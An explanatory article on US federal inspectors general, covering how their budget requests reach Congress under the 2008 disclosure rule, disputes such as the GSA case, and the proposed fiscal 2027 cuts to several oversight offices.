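# Separate budget requests and resource autonomy for inspectors general

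## Inspectors general and the money they depend on

An inspector general (IG) is an official who works inside a government body, audits and investigates it, and reports to the head of that body and to the legislature. In the US federal government, each IG leads an office of inspector general (OIG), a staff of auditors, investigators and inspectors who look for waste, fraud and abuse in the body's programmes. Federal law provided for 70 IG posts as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

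Before Congress votes on an OIG's annual budget, the head of the agency and the President have the most say over the amount, and they also run the programmes that the IG audits. A company's internal auditors face the same problem when the managers they check set their budget. An overseer has resource autonomy when it can obtain and use money, staff and tools without the consent of those it oversees. Federal IGs have considerable legal independence but less resource autonomy.

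### Why Congress put the inspector inside the agency

Some agencies had audit and investigation units long before they had IGs. Congress created an "Inspector General and Comptroller" for the State Department in 1959, and the Kennedy administration set up an IG at the Department of Agriculture in 1962. The immediate model for the present system came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units. A House committee recommended putting all the department's auditors and investigators under a single official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that post by law in 1976, added one at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and extended the arrangement to 12 departments and large agencies with the Inspector General Act of 1978.

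The Senate committee that reported the 1978 bill saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in putting auditors under the person whose programmes they audit. Moving the auditors out of the agency would remove that conflict, and Congress already had an outside auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to the Congressional Research Service, the case for keeping the IG inside is that staff who watch one agency for years learn its programmes well enough to assess them in depth, and can advise its head as well as criticise. The Senate committee expected friction between IGs and agency heads but judged that the advantages outweighed the risks.

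The law tries to manage the friction through dual reporting. Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, which holds the current text of the 1978 Act, the IG works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, or of the next in rank if the head delegates the task, and of nobody else in the agency. Neither official may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one, although some agency heads may do so on national security grounds. The IG's office must also keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems in the agency's programmes.

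Much of what an IG formally reports to Congress goes through the agency head. Twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October, the IG gives the head a report on the office's work. The head then has 30 days to send it to Congress, and may attach comments but may not change the text. When an IG reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head has seven days to forward the report. The head may, however, propose a different budget figure from the one the IG requested.

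The President can also dismiss the IG of a department, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons. Early in his second term President Trump removed 18 IGs without that notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that the removals were improper but did not order reinstatement at that preliminary stage, since the President could give the notice and remove them again. A smaller budget attracts less attention than a dismissal, and it also constrains the next IG.

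### Where each office's money sits

The primer sorts the 70 IGs into three types. The 33 establishment IGs cover the cabinet departments and larger agencies, such as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and NASA. Another 30 cover what the law calls designated federal entities (DFEs), mostly smaller boards, commissions and corporations, including the National Science Foundation, Amtrak and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other seven have permanent posts under separate statutes, two in intelligence and five in agencies that serve Congress. Congress has also created temporary "special" IGs, such as one to track spending on rebuilding Afghanistan, but none is now operating.

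| Type of IG | Number | Who appoints the IG | Where the money sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | 33 | President, with Senate consent | Separate account |
| DFE | 30 | Head of the entity | Normally the entity's own account |
| Other permanent: CIA and Intelligence Community | 2 | President, with Senate consent | Separate account |
| Other permanent: legislative-branch agencies | 5 | Head of the agency | The agency's own account |

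By this count, 35 IGs have separate accounts and 35 do not. Those with separate accounts are the presidential appointees. An IG appointed by the head of the audited body normally also draws money from that body's account.

In 1988, Congress gave each establishment IG a separate account, which in US budget law is roughly one paragraph of an appropriations act (a law by which Congress permits stated sums to be spent for stated purposes). The separate account limits an agency's power to move its IG's money to other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) defines a transfer as moving money from one account to another, and reprogramming as moving money from one purpose to another within the same account. An agency may make a transfer only if a statute specifically allows it, but it may generally reprogram money unless a statute forbids it.

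So a cabinet secretary who wanted to spend the IG's money on new computers for the department would need transfer authority from Congress. The chair of a small commission whose IG shares the commission's account generally would not. Congress can narrow this gap by requiring notice. In its fiscal 2023 appropriations for DHS, for example, it barred any reprogramming that cut a programme's money or personnel by 10% or more unless the department told the appropriations committees at least 15 days ahead. The committees can set similar terms for the money of a DFE's IG. But the limit on transfers applies by default, whereas a notice requirement applies only if Congress chooses to write one.

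A separate account protects an inspector general's money from the agency head once Congress has granted it. It does not affect how much Congress grants or remove the White House from the budget process.

### One budget year, step by step

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Work on a budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins.

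In spring the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget, tells agencies what kind of budget request it expects and sometimes sets a ceiling. The inspector general (IG) submits an estimate to the agency head, who decides what to request for the agency, including the IG. The head usually sends the request to OMB in September, about 13 months before the money would become available.

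**The President's budget.** OMB's examiners go through the requests, their superiors review the result, and OMB tells each agency the figure it has settled on, a step called "passback". An agency may appeal to the OMB director and in some cases to the President, who makes the final decision and may change any agency's request under *Title 31* of the U.S. Code. The budget is due in Congress on the first Monday in February, though Presidents sometimes submit it late. Since 2008, the budget has had to show each executive-branch IG's own estimate beside the President's figure.

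The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting 85 full-time posts and a net $22 million, nearly, from the DHS inspector general, while the department's budget as a whole would grow by 5.7% to $118.4 billion, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. Part of the saving would come from ending contracts for work such as digital forensics and data analysis. The White House acknowledged in its budget documents that the loss of staff would reduce the office's capacity to oversee the department and to take on audits that Congress requests.

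Congress decides the appropriation and need not follow the President's figure. Its appropriations subcommittees question agency officials, whose testimony OMB may review beforehand so that it fits the President's policy. Congress then passes its spending bills, 12 in a normal year, and the President signs or vetoes them.

Congress often passes its regular spending bills late, and until it does, a continuing resolution keeps agencies running, broadly at the previous year's rate. The Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) reports that fiscal 2027 opened under one, which the President signed on 2 September 2026 and which runs to 11 December. While the old rate continues, neither a proposed cut to an IG's budget nor an increase the IG needs for new work takes effect. Congress can write exceptions, or "anomalies", into a continuing resolution, and the law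 firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes how OMB sends Congress a list of the ones it wants. An IG who needs an exception is better placed with OMB's support, which gives the White House a say here too.

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, an agency that depends on annual appropriations runs out of money. DHS's funding lapsed on 14 February 2026, and the lapse had lasted more than 60 days when its officials testified to a House subcommittee in April, according to the public radio station KIOS's *Top five takeaways from Homeland Security budget hearings* (2026). FedScoop found that funding lapses had limited the work of the department's IG for much of six months, and that the office had not posted its last two semiannual reports, although the wait for the secretary's sign-off may explain part of the delay. Immigration and Customs Enforcement,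 which the IG oversees, kept paying its officers from $75 billion that Congress had granted it the summer before. The President later ordered pay for all the department's employees. Still, an agency with money from several sources can keep operating through a lapse that hampers the office auditing it.

OMB releases an agency's appropriation in portions, usually by quarter or by project, through a process called apportionment. Congress introduced this control to stop agencies from spending a year's money in the first few months. OMB must apportion the money at least 20 days before the fiscal year starts or within 30 days after the appropriation becomes law, whichever is later. It may attach footnotes that make part of the money available only after some event, such as an action by the agency. OMB apportions money for establishment IGs as it does for their departments, and it can use this power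 to hold money back.

**Hiring and spending.** The office can commit the money only at this stage, mainly by hiring people and signing contracts. By law, the IG chooses the staff and manages the office's resources. Many appropriations last a single fiscal year, after which the office may use what remains to pay for existing commitments but not to make new ones. An IG who receives a one-year appropriation for 20 auditors and cannot hire them by 30 September cannot use that money to hire them in October.

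### Who may ask Congress for money

Federal law limits when an IG who thinks the President's figure is too low can tell Congress so. Under section 1108(e) of U.S. Code Title 31, an officer or employee of an agency may send Congress or one of its committees a funding estimate, a funding request or a request for an increase "only when requested by either House of Congress".

The rule dates from the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. Before then, agencies sent their estimates to Congress separately, either directly or through the Treasury Secretary, and the President's role varied. The Act made the President responsible for a single budget for the whole executive branch. There is a sound argument for a single budget. Every office head, IGs included, can think of good uses for more money, and the President could hardly set priorities among them if they all lobbied Congress separately.

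Congress has made exceptions. In 1976 it required the Interstate Commerce Commission, a transport regulator since abolished, to send its budget requests to Congress at the same time as to the President or OMB. Some agencies still have similar "bypass" authority, but the Congressional Research Service notes that OMB publishes no full list of them. The President may still propose a different figure for these agencies, which gives Congress two to compare.

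For IGs without such an exception, the general rule is in tension with dual reporting. An IG must tell Congress about the agency's failings, but may not send Congress a request for the money to look for them unless either house asks for one. Members need some reason to think that the President's figure is too low before they ask.

### Three ways to starve an overseer

An agency head or a White House that wants less scrutiny can act at three points in this sequence without forbidding a single audit.

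One way to limit an IG's funding is to request too little. The agency head or OMB lowers the IG's estimate before Congress votes, and section 1108(e) keeps the IG from lobbying for the difference.

An administration can also withhold money that Congress has granted. OMB can apportion it late or with conditions, or the President can propose cancelling it so near the end of the fiscal year that it expires before Congress responds. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, calls such a late proposal a "pocket rescission" and reports that GAO considers it unlawful but the administration does not.

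The last way to constrain an IG is to stop the office from hiring. Even if Congress appropriates the full amount and OMB releases it, a hiring freeze or slow approval process can keep posts empty until 30 September, when a one-year appropriation lapses, and the audits do not happen. Showing Congress the IG's original estimate can help only when the request is inadequate, not when the office is waiting for OMB to release its money or for permission to fill its vacancies.

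## How the separate budget request works

The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 introduced the requirement, now in section 406(g) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, that the President's budget show each executive-branch IG's original request. The IG sends the request to the agency head, and Congress sees it because the President must disclose it. An early version of the 2008 bill would have given IGs the right to send Congress a budget of their own, and people often describe the current rule as if it did the same.

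### From the inspector general to the President's budget

Each year the IG gives the agency head a budget estimate and request. The request includes a total for the office's operations and a separate amount for training. The IG must certify that the training amount meets all of the office's training requirements for the year. The IG also identifies and justifies the resources needed to support the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). The 2008 Act created CIGIE to train IG staff, develop professional standards and handle allegations of misconduct against IGs. According to the Congressional Research Service, CIGIE's members provide most of its money, each contributing a proportion of their annual funding.

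The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hoped that separate budget figures for CIGIE would encourage adequate funding for training and for the council's other work. The two older councils that CIGIE replaced had no dedicated staff and ran on a "shoestring budget", the committee wrote in *Inspector General Reform Act of 2007* (2008), its report on the bill. H.R. 9725, a bill before the House in 2026, would abolish CIGIE and hand some of its functions to OMB. In *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), the watchdog group CREW and other nonprofits urged a House committee to reject the bill.

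The agency head then sends the agency's proposed budget to the President, in practice to OMB. The proposal must include a total for the IG, amounts for training and for CIGIE, and any comments from the IG. At this stage the IG may comment on any reduction, however small, but the President does not have to forward every comment.

When the President's budget goes to Congress, it must contain five things:

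1. the IG's original estimate, in a separate statement;
2. the amount that the President requests for each IG;
3. the amount that the President requests for IG training;
4. the amount that the President requests for CIGIE;
5. the IG's comments, if the IG concludes that the President's budget would "substantially inhibit" the IG from performing the duties of the office.

Suppose an IG asks for $10 million, the agency head lowers the request to $9 million, and OMB settles on $8.5 million. The budget must show the $10 million and the $8.5 million, but it need not show the agency head's $9 million. Members of Congress can then see that the executive branch cut $1.5 million, but not that the agency head made two-thirds of the cut. This omission matters because an agency head whose programmes are under audit has a more direct motive to cut the auditor's budget than an OMB examiner has. The IG's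 comments may explain who made the cut, but the President has to publish them only if the IG considers the damage to the office's work substantial.

The disclosure is useful mainly because it gives members of Congress a reason to ask the IG about the missing $1.5 million. Under section 1108(e), the IG cannot request that money unless asked.

### When an inspector general objects

The comments are the only one of the five items in which an IG can explain how a lower figure would affect the office. The President must publish them only if the IG concludes that the budget would "substantially" inhibit the office. The IG does not need the agency head or OMB to agree, and section 406(g) sets no test, such as a percentage cut, a number of lost posts or a list of audits the office would have to drop. An IG could reasonably object to a 3% increase if the agency had just taken on a large new programme.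 But an IG who expects a cut to delay a few audits may think it harmful without thinking it would substantially inhibit the office, and the President then need not publish the complaint.

The timing is also awkward. OMB settles the amount in the President's budget at passback, and the IG's comment on that amount has to appear in the same budget. The IG must therefore learn the figure and write any objection between passback and the budget's release, but section 406(g) sets no deadline for OMB to tell the IG the figure.

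An objection does not require the President to raise the figure or reply, or Congress to hold a hearing or vote more money. Section 406(g) sets no penalty for a President who leaves out the comment or the original estimate. In a 2018 report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the minority staff of a Senate committee questioned whether the President was consistently following the rules.

An objection may also put the IG at risk, because an establishment IG who objects is publicly contradicting the President, who can dismiss the IG. An IG who thinks the budget is too small may therefore decide not to comment, so the absence of a comment is weak evidence that an office has enough money.

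### The dispute at the General Services Administration

One of the disputes before the 2008 Act was at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services and manages buildings for other federal agencies. In 2006 its administrator, Lurita Doan, cut the increase the IG had requested for fiscal 2008 from 30% to 7%, according to Government Executive's *GSA chief at odds with agency auditors* (2006). According to the IG's internal notes, agency officials could not remember an administrator revising the request before.

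Doan also planned to stop paying the IG's office $5 million a year to examine the prices vendors offered before GSA awarded them certain contracts. The auditors credited this work with saving about $2 billion in two and a half years. Doan said small businesses would take it over. The IG's spokesman said Doan had recommended carrying out only half the audits proposed for fiscal 2007, but Doan said her task force had increased the number. A member of the task force argued that some of the audits were premature because they would have examined a newly merged purchasing organisation after about three months of operations.

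Doan defended the cut by saying previous administrators had been "unwilling to apply common budget discipline" to the IG. This is a fair argument in principle, since someone has to weigh the IG's request against the agency's other needs, but her other reported remarks make it harder to treat the cut as ordinary thrift. The IG's spokesman, who attended a meeting with her that August, said she had referred to inspectors as terrorists. She later conceded that she should perhaps choose her words more carefully. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to her that her office was "essentially removing the IG's independence".

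In February 2007 the President's budget proposed $47.4 million for the office in fiscal 2008. Government Executive's *Budget would sustain GSA auditors' role in pre-award contract reviews* (2007) reported that the IG had asked for $53.6 million. That request was about 21% above the $44.3 million GSA had sought for fiscal 2007, so the 30% in the earlier report was probably calculated from a different base. The budget kept the $5 million for price reviews, on the understanding that the IG would help GSA test "alternative methods" of doing them. The House had just voted to raise the office's fiscal 2007 appropriation to $52.3 million, $8 million more than the agency had requested.

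The IG's original figure became public because a news outlet obtained internal budget documents. Under the 2008 rule, now section 406(g), the President would have had to publish it. The same documents contained an intermediate figure of $47.8 million, which suggests that nearly all of the reduction came before the White House's final decision. The rule would not have made the intermediate figure public, nor would it have required GSA to keep buying price reviews from its IG.

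The Smithsonian Institution, which runs national museums, was another example. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Improving Government Accountability Act* (2007), a report on the House bill, the Smithsonian's IG, Debra Ritt, said that its chief executive had pressed her to drop an audit of senior officials' expenses. She went ahead, the audit found excessive spending, and the chief executive resigned. Ritt resigned soon afterwards in response to cuts in her office's budget. In a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, a sponsor of the Senate bill said that the State Department's IG, accused of failing to investigate contracting fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan, had answered that his agency had not given him enough money to do it.

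These accounts do not establish how common such cuts were, and some come from only one side of a dispute. The State Department IG may even have been unwilling to investigate, since the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform also recorded allegations that this IG had halted investigations to protect the administration. An IG who does not want to investigate can blame a small budget. A published request makes that excuse easier to check, because Congress can see whether the IG asked for the money.

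### Direct submission and the White House's objection

H.R. 928, which Representative Jim Cooper introduced in February 2007, offered a stronger remedy. Under the version that the House committee approved, IGs would have gained an exception to section 1108(e), and an IG could have sent a budget estimate to OMB and the relevant committees of Congress as well as to the agency head. The President's budget would have had to show Congress each IG's request and compare it with what the agency head had asked for.

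On 1 October 2007 the Bush administration threatened to veto the bill, in part because of these provisions. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007) argued that the President's control over the executive branch's budget requests has a basis in the Constitution, and that direct submission would allow IGs to "circumvent" it. It also argued that the existing process, which had included IGs since 1978, took account of long-range planning and priorities across the government, and that the administration saw no evidence that this process left IGs unable to do their work. The White House also opposed disclosing each IG's request as a separate line in the budget.

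Two days later the House passed the bill by 404 votes to 11, a margin large enough to override a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General* (2007) noted. But the House had already weakened the budget section. The version sent to the Senate, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Improving Government Accountability Act* (2007), no longer has IGs send Congress an estimate. Instead, it requires them to tell the relevant committees if the agency head's request would "substantially inhibit" their work. The section kept the heading "Direct submission of budget requests to Congress", which may have encouraged the mistaken description of the law.

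McCaskill (2007) and three colleagues introduced a separate Senate bill that November. The Senate committee's version moved the IG's objection into the President's budget. The final Act kept the House bill's number but largely followed the Senate's wording on budgets. Its one notable change was to limit the comments the President must publish.

| Version | What the IG could tell Congress directly | What the President had to publish |
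|---|---|---|
| House committee, September 2007 | A full budget estimate | The IG's request, compared with the agency head's |
| House, October 2007 | That the agency head's request would substantially inhibit the office | The IG's request |
| Senate committee, February 2008 | Nothing new | The IG's estimate, the President's figures and any comments from the IG |
| Enacted, October 2008 | Nothing new | The IG's estimate, the President's figures and the IG's comments if the President's budget would substantially inhibit the office |

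The Center for Effective Government's *Bill Improving Inspectors General Independence Passes Congress* attributes the changes in the final bill to a wish to win White House support. Congress limited the comments and also changed their subject. In both the House version and the Senate committee's version, the phrase "substantially inhibit" applied to the agency head's request, but in the enacted law it applies to the President's budget. If an agency head made a deep cut and OMB reversed it, the IG would have nothing to report to Congress, which seems sensible. But an IG who does object now has to object to the President's own proposal, which is harder for a presidential appointee to do.

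The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs answered the constitutional objection in its section-by-section explanation of the bill. It wrote that the provision would give Congress "transparency" into IG funding without interfering with the right of the agency head or the President to formulate a budget and send it to Congress. This is a sufficient answer to the objection about direct submission, mainly because the Senate's bill did not have IGs submit their requests directly to Congress. The President would have to publish an IG's figure but could still recommend any amount.

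The reply did not settle the argument over disclosure. When President Bush signed the Act on 14 October 2008, he wrote that its budget section "purport[ed]" to regulate the content of his budget submissions. He reasoned that a budget submission is a recommendation for legislation, and that the Constitution lets the President judge which measures to recommend (Bush, 2008, *Statement on Signing the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008*). He said the executive branch would read the section consistently with that power. He did not say he would omit anything, but a later President could cite his reading to argue that the disclosure is optional.

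There are good answers to this objection. Congress had prescribed parts of the President's budget long before 2008, including the separate account for each establishment IG. The President can also report an IG's request without recommending it. The requirement to include an IG's comments is harder to defend, because it makes the President publish a subordinate's criticism in his own proposal. In an earlier, similar dispute, *Statement of Administration Policy* (Reagan, 1988) warned that the President's advisers would recommend vetoing that year's IG amendments unless Congress made several changes, including making the bill's reporting requirements for IGs acceptable under the separation of powers.

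The White House's practical argument looks weaker in light of the GSA dispute. Only eight months earlier, the President had proposed $6.2 million less than the GSA's IG wanted. The shortfall does not prove that the office could not do its job, though, and Congress had no reason to assume that IGs always use money and independence well. The House committee's list of recent incidents included the IG of NASA, who had abused his authority and created a hostile work environment, according to a committee of the IGs' own council. Disclosure leaves someone else to judge whether the IG's request is reasonable. Direct submission would have done so too, since Congress would still have set the amount. The main difference is that an IG with direct submission would not have depended on the President to publish the figure.

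### Inspectors general under other rules

Section 406(g) applies to establishment and DFE IGs. The IGs for the CIA and for the intelligence community as a whole have comparable budget provisions in their own statutes. The rules for the five IGs in agencies that serve Congress vary much more.

GAO's own IG comes closest to direct submission. As of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, this IG's office develops a separate budget estimate, which reaches Congress without alteration by the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. The White House's objection to H.R. 928 has little force here because GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so its IG's estimate does not bypass the President's control over executive-branch requests. The arrangement does prevent the Comptroller General, whose agency the IG audits, from lowering the figure before Congress sees it.

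The statutes for the IGs of the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress do not explicitly require a budget estimate separate from the agency's. It is unclear whether the law requires one for the IGs of the Government Publishing Office and the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the Capitol's buildings. Their statutes incorporate parts of the section of the Inspector General Act that now contains the budget rule, but Congress added that rule in 2008, when both offices already existed in law. In *Hassett v. Welch* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a statute that adopts specific provisions of another normally adopts them as they stood at the time, without later additions. On that principle, the two IGs' statutes would not include the budget rule. The Congressional Research Service describes the principle but leaves the legal question open. Some legislative-branch IGs have prepared separate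 estimates anyway, and the Library of Congress published one for fiscal 2022.

The Postal Service's IG also has unusual protection against removal. This IG serves a renewable seven-year term and can be removed only for cause and with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission. Nearly all other IGs serve indefinitely, though H.R. 928 originally would have given them seven-year terms too. Protection against removal makes it safer for an IG to object to a low budget. But it does not by itself raise the budget, and managers who cannot easily remove an IG may have more reason to keep the office small.

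### A published request from the CFTC

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has a very small IG's office. For fiscal 2014 the CFTC published the following figures under the Inspector General Act:

| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1,410,000 | $1,430,000 |
| Training | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Contribution to CIGIE | $3,830 | $4,180 |
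| Full-time equivalent (FTE) staff | 6 | 6 |

A full-time equivalent is one full-time post's worth of work in a year. The total rose by $20,000, or 1.4%, with no change in staff, and training came to about $1,333 for each post. The information is limited, but it lets members of Congress see that six people oversee a national financial regulator, which some might consider too few.

The disclosure does not separate the IG's original request from the amount in the budget. It gives one total for each year, described as the amount included in the "OMB Budget and Performance Estimate". If the IG had asked for eight staff and the commission had agreed to six, the published figures would be the same as if the IG had asked for six. The note includes no comment from the IG and does not say whether the IG wanted to make one. It also omits the IG's certification that $8,000 would cover the office's training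 requirements.

The $1.43 million total also combines the salaries and benefits of the six staff with a proportional share of indirect costs such as rent, utilities, communications and equipment. Agency heads have a separate legal duty to provide their IGs with office space and equipment, and the IG cannot use a share of the commission's rent to hire another auditor. Without a breakdown, a reader cannot tell how much of the total the IG was free to spend on audits and investigations.

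## Whether disclosed requests protect inspectors general's budgets

An IG's budget request can protect the IG's budget only if the President publishes it. Then either the President must propose an amount close to the request or Congress must make up the difference.

### Requests missing from the President's budget

In 2018, the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs checked how the President's fiscal 2019 budget treated IGs. Senator Claire McCaskill, who had introduced the Senate version of the reform in 2007, led the work. The staff examined 27 of the 73 federal IGs at the time, at 24 large agencies, according to *Knowing Their Worth*, a summary by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog nonprofit.

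The staff found no original request for 16 of the 27. For nine of the other 11, the President proposed less than the IG asked for. The nine reductions totaled $97.4 million, or 7.6%.

Staff of the party opposed to the President wrote this report, and they had reason to present his budget in a bad light. But anyone can check the counts against public documents, and the finding that 16 requests were missing does not depend on any judgment about how much money an IG should have.

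The 7.6% average is less informative than it looks because two offices account for about three quarters of the total reduction. The IG for Health and Human Services requested $439 million and the President proposed $388 million. The IG for Homeland Security requested $184 million and the President proposed $162 million. Each office would have lost about 12% of its request. If the staff calculated the 7.6% on the combined requests of the nine offices, the other seven would have lost less than 4% on average.

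The missing requests could bias the average in either direction. An administration might leave out the requests it had cut most deeply, or agencies might not bother to publish requests that the President had accepted in full. The study also compares requests with proposals, so it does not show whether Congress made up the difference.

### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The proposed cuts for fiscal 2027 are larger. *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, found that the IGs of cabinet departments would receive 12% less on average than in fiscal 2024. Interior and Justice would each lose 28% and Commerce 21%, but Defense would lose only 6%, State 4%, and Health and Human Services 2%. Because these figures compare the proposals with fiscal 2024 funding, they do not show how far the President went below what the IGs requested.

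Piper also points out that the IGs for Defense and for Health and Human Services were Trump appointees whom the Senate had confirmed within the previous four months. The five departments facing the steepest combined cuts to money and staff had no permanent IG and no nominee. Piper reads this as a deliberate effort to weaken those offices. The pattern could also arise because an office without a permanent head has no one with enough standing to argue for it while the department and OMB settle its budget.

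*Trump Cuts the Inspectors General* (Lett and Edwards 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, projects that the administration's plans would cut IG spending by 23% after inflation between fiscal 2025 and 2031. It uses budget data for about four fifths of IG spending and estimates for the rest. The figures for later years come from the administration's own projections, which do not bind Congress or a future President, so the 23% is better read as the administration's intent than as a forecast.

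To see whether the IGs' own requests appear, one has to look at the budget justifications, the documents in which each office explains its part of the President's budget to Congress. The practice varies a great deal, as these five offices show (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Office of inspector general | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | IG's request, fiscal 2027 | President's proposal, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
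| Transportation | 113.0 | 116.5 | 104.8 |
| Postal Service | 274.0 | 280.4 | 241.5 |
| AmeriCorps | 8.6 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Veterans Affairs | 296.0 | Not shown | 284.0 |
| Justice | 149.0 | Not shown | 107.5 |

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Estimates* discloses the budget process most fully. The IG asked the department for $116.5 million, and the department accepted that figure. OMB then allowed $104.8 million, which the office states "would substantially inhibit" its ability to carry out its mission. Because the document includes the department's figure, readers can see that the cut came from OMB and not from the department the IG audits. However, the office's comment is a single sentence that mostly repeats the general purposes of the Inspector General Act, and it does not tell Congress which audits the office would drop.

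The much smaller IG's office at AmeriCorps, the federal agency that funds community service programmes, sent Congress a much longer objection. In *Comments of Stephen Ravas, Official Performing the Duties of the Inspector General*, Ravas (2026) asked for $10.1 million and wrote that the proposed $5.6 million would make meaningful oversight "impossible". He itemised the $1.5 million increase he wanted over 2026: $850,000 for a deputy and three auditors, $375,000 for an outside audit and an outside evaluation, and $275,000 for support services. Members of Congress who agreed with only part of his case could therefore see how much that part would cost.

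The $275,000 is there because AmeriCorps had told the office that it would stop handling the office's purchasing, a service it had provided since 1993 and still provided to the rest of the agency. Ravas also saw signs that AmeriCorps might withdraw help with personnel and travel. By withdrawing such services, an agency can reduce what its IG's budget can buy without changing the amount, and Congress may not notice unless the IG reports it.

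The President's figure for AmeriCorps assumed that Congress would abolish the agency, and Ravas's objection applied only if the agency kept operating. An IG needs less money when the agency it audits is about to close, so the $4.5 million gap is largely a disagreement about whether AmeriCorps should exist.

The justifications for Veterans Affairs and Justice each include a passage, responding to the IG Act, that gives the office's total, the amount for training and the contribution to CIGIE, but neither passage shows what the IG originally asked for. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) calls $284 million the office's "request", and a reader cannot tell whether the IG chose that figure or received it from OMB. Even Transportation's document, which does separate the IG's figure from OMB's, opens by saying that the office "requests" $104.8 million,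 an amount it later calls inadequate. Section 406(g) requires disclosure in the President's budget, not in each justification, so the missing figures could appear in another volume, where appropriators would have to look for them.

The omission is more serious at the Department of Justice because the proposed cut is so deep. The Office of the Inspector General's *FY 2027 Performance Budget* warns that the cut would force the office to limit its work on FBI national security programmes, federal prisons, and billions of dollars in grants and contracts. The warning is close in substance to a "substantially inhibit" comment, but the office does not use the phrase, and the warning comes well before the passage on the Act's requirements.

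Some of these proposals preserved money set aside for a particular kind of oversight. Since fiscal 2015 Congress has moved $10 million a year from the Crime Victims Fund to the Justice IG to audit how the fund's money is spent. The President's proposal kept that transfer intact while cutting the rest of the office's appropriation by 30%. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the IG's main appropriation would fall by almost $5.5 million to about $37.8 million, while a separate $11.3 million for overseeing the Superfund clean-up programme would stay the same, according to *Agency watchdogs face steep spending cuts in Trump's budget plan* (Bogardus, 2026). But such money is not reliably protected. The IG at the Office of Personnel Management gets most of its money from trust funds, and figures in OPM OIG's *Office of the Inspector General* show that portion falling by 10%, slightly more than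 the rest.

### How much Congress restored

The Postal Service's IG offers a complete test, with a published request, a proposal and an enacted amount for the same year. For fiscal 2026 the USPS OIG asked for $306.7 million and the President proposed $263.5 million, a gap of $43.2 million. Congress enacted $274.0 million, as the USPS OIG reported in its justification for the following year. The share of the gap that Congress restored was therefore:

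(274.0 − 263.5) ÷ (306.7 − 263.5) = 10.5 ÷ 43.2, or about 24%.

The same figures are also consistent with disclosure having had little effect. The President's proposal was 1.8% below the previous year's funding, which was therefore about $268 million, and Congress's figure was roughly 2% above that amount. Someone who had never seen the IG's request could have predicted Congress's figure fairly closely by assuming a small increase over the previous year.

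For fiscal 2027 the Postal Service's IG asked for $280.4 million, $26 million less than it had requested the year before and only 2% more than Congress had just enacted. The office may have needed less. Or it may have lowered its request to an amount Congress seemed likely to approve, in which case the published figure no longer shows its full needs.

The previous year's appropriation is also a fair guide to what the other offices receive. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, appropriations stayed at $149 million for the Justice IG, including Crime Victims Fund money, and at $296 million for the Veterans Affairs IG. Transportation's fell by 3%. AmeriCorps was the exception, as Congress gave its IG $1 million (13%) more, most of which went to audits. Piper found that Congress had not let IG funding fall on average since fiscal 2024, despite the President's proposals to reduce it.

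An IG whose funding stays level while costs rise can lose capacity for years, even if Congress rejects every cut the President proposes. About 80% of the Justice IG's budget pays for staff, and the office expects its contribution to their health insurance to rise by 9% in January 2027.

Congress does not always protect these budgets either. Ravas recounts that the AmeriCorps IG's funding fell by 49% in fiscal 2012, with no explanation, and that the office had to lay off most of its auditors and investigators. It was still rebuilding in 2026. The disclosure rule had been in force for more than three years when the cut took effect, and Congress at the very least allowed the cut.

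Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 spending bills. By late November 2026 the House had passed three of the 12 regular bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its draft bills on 16 November. Akin reported in December that OMB had since sent Congress its list of exceptions for a further continuing resolution, which would run to 31 March. Under that resolution, IGs would operate on roughly their 2026 funding for half the fiscal year. This would leave the Justice IG far better off than the President's proposal would, but it would not pay for the auditors Ravas wants to hire.

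The House has at least responded to the proposal for Homeland Security. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Mark* (2026), a draft bill from June, would give that IG $227.1 million. H.R. 9310 includes the same amount, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that publishes bills.

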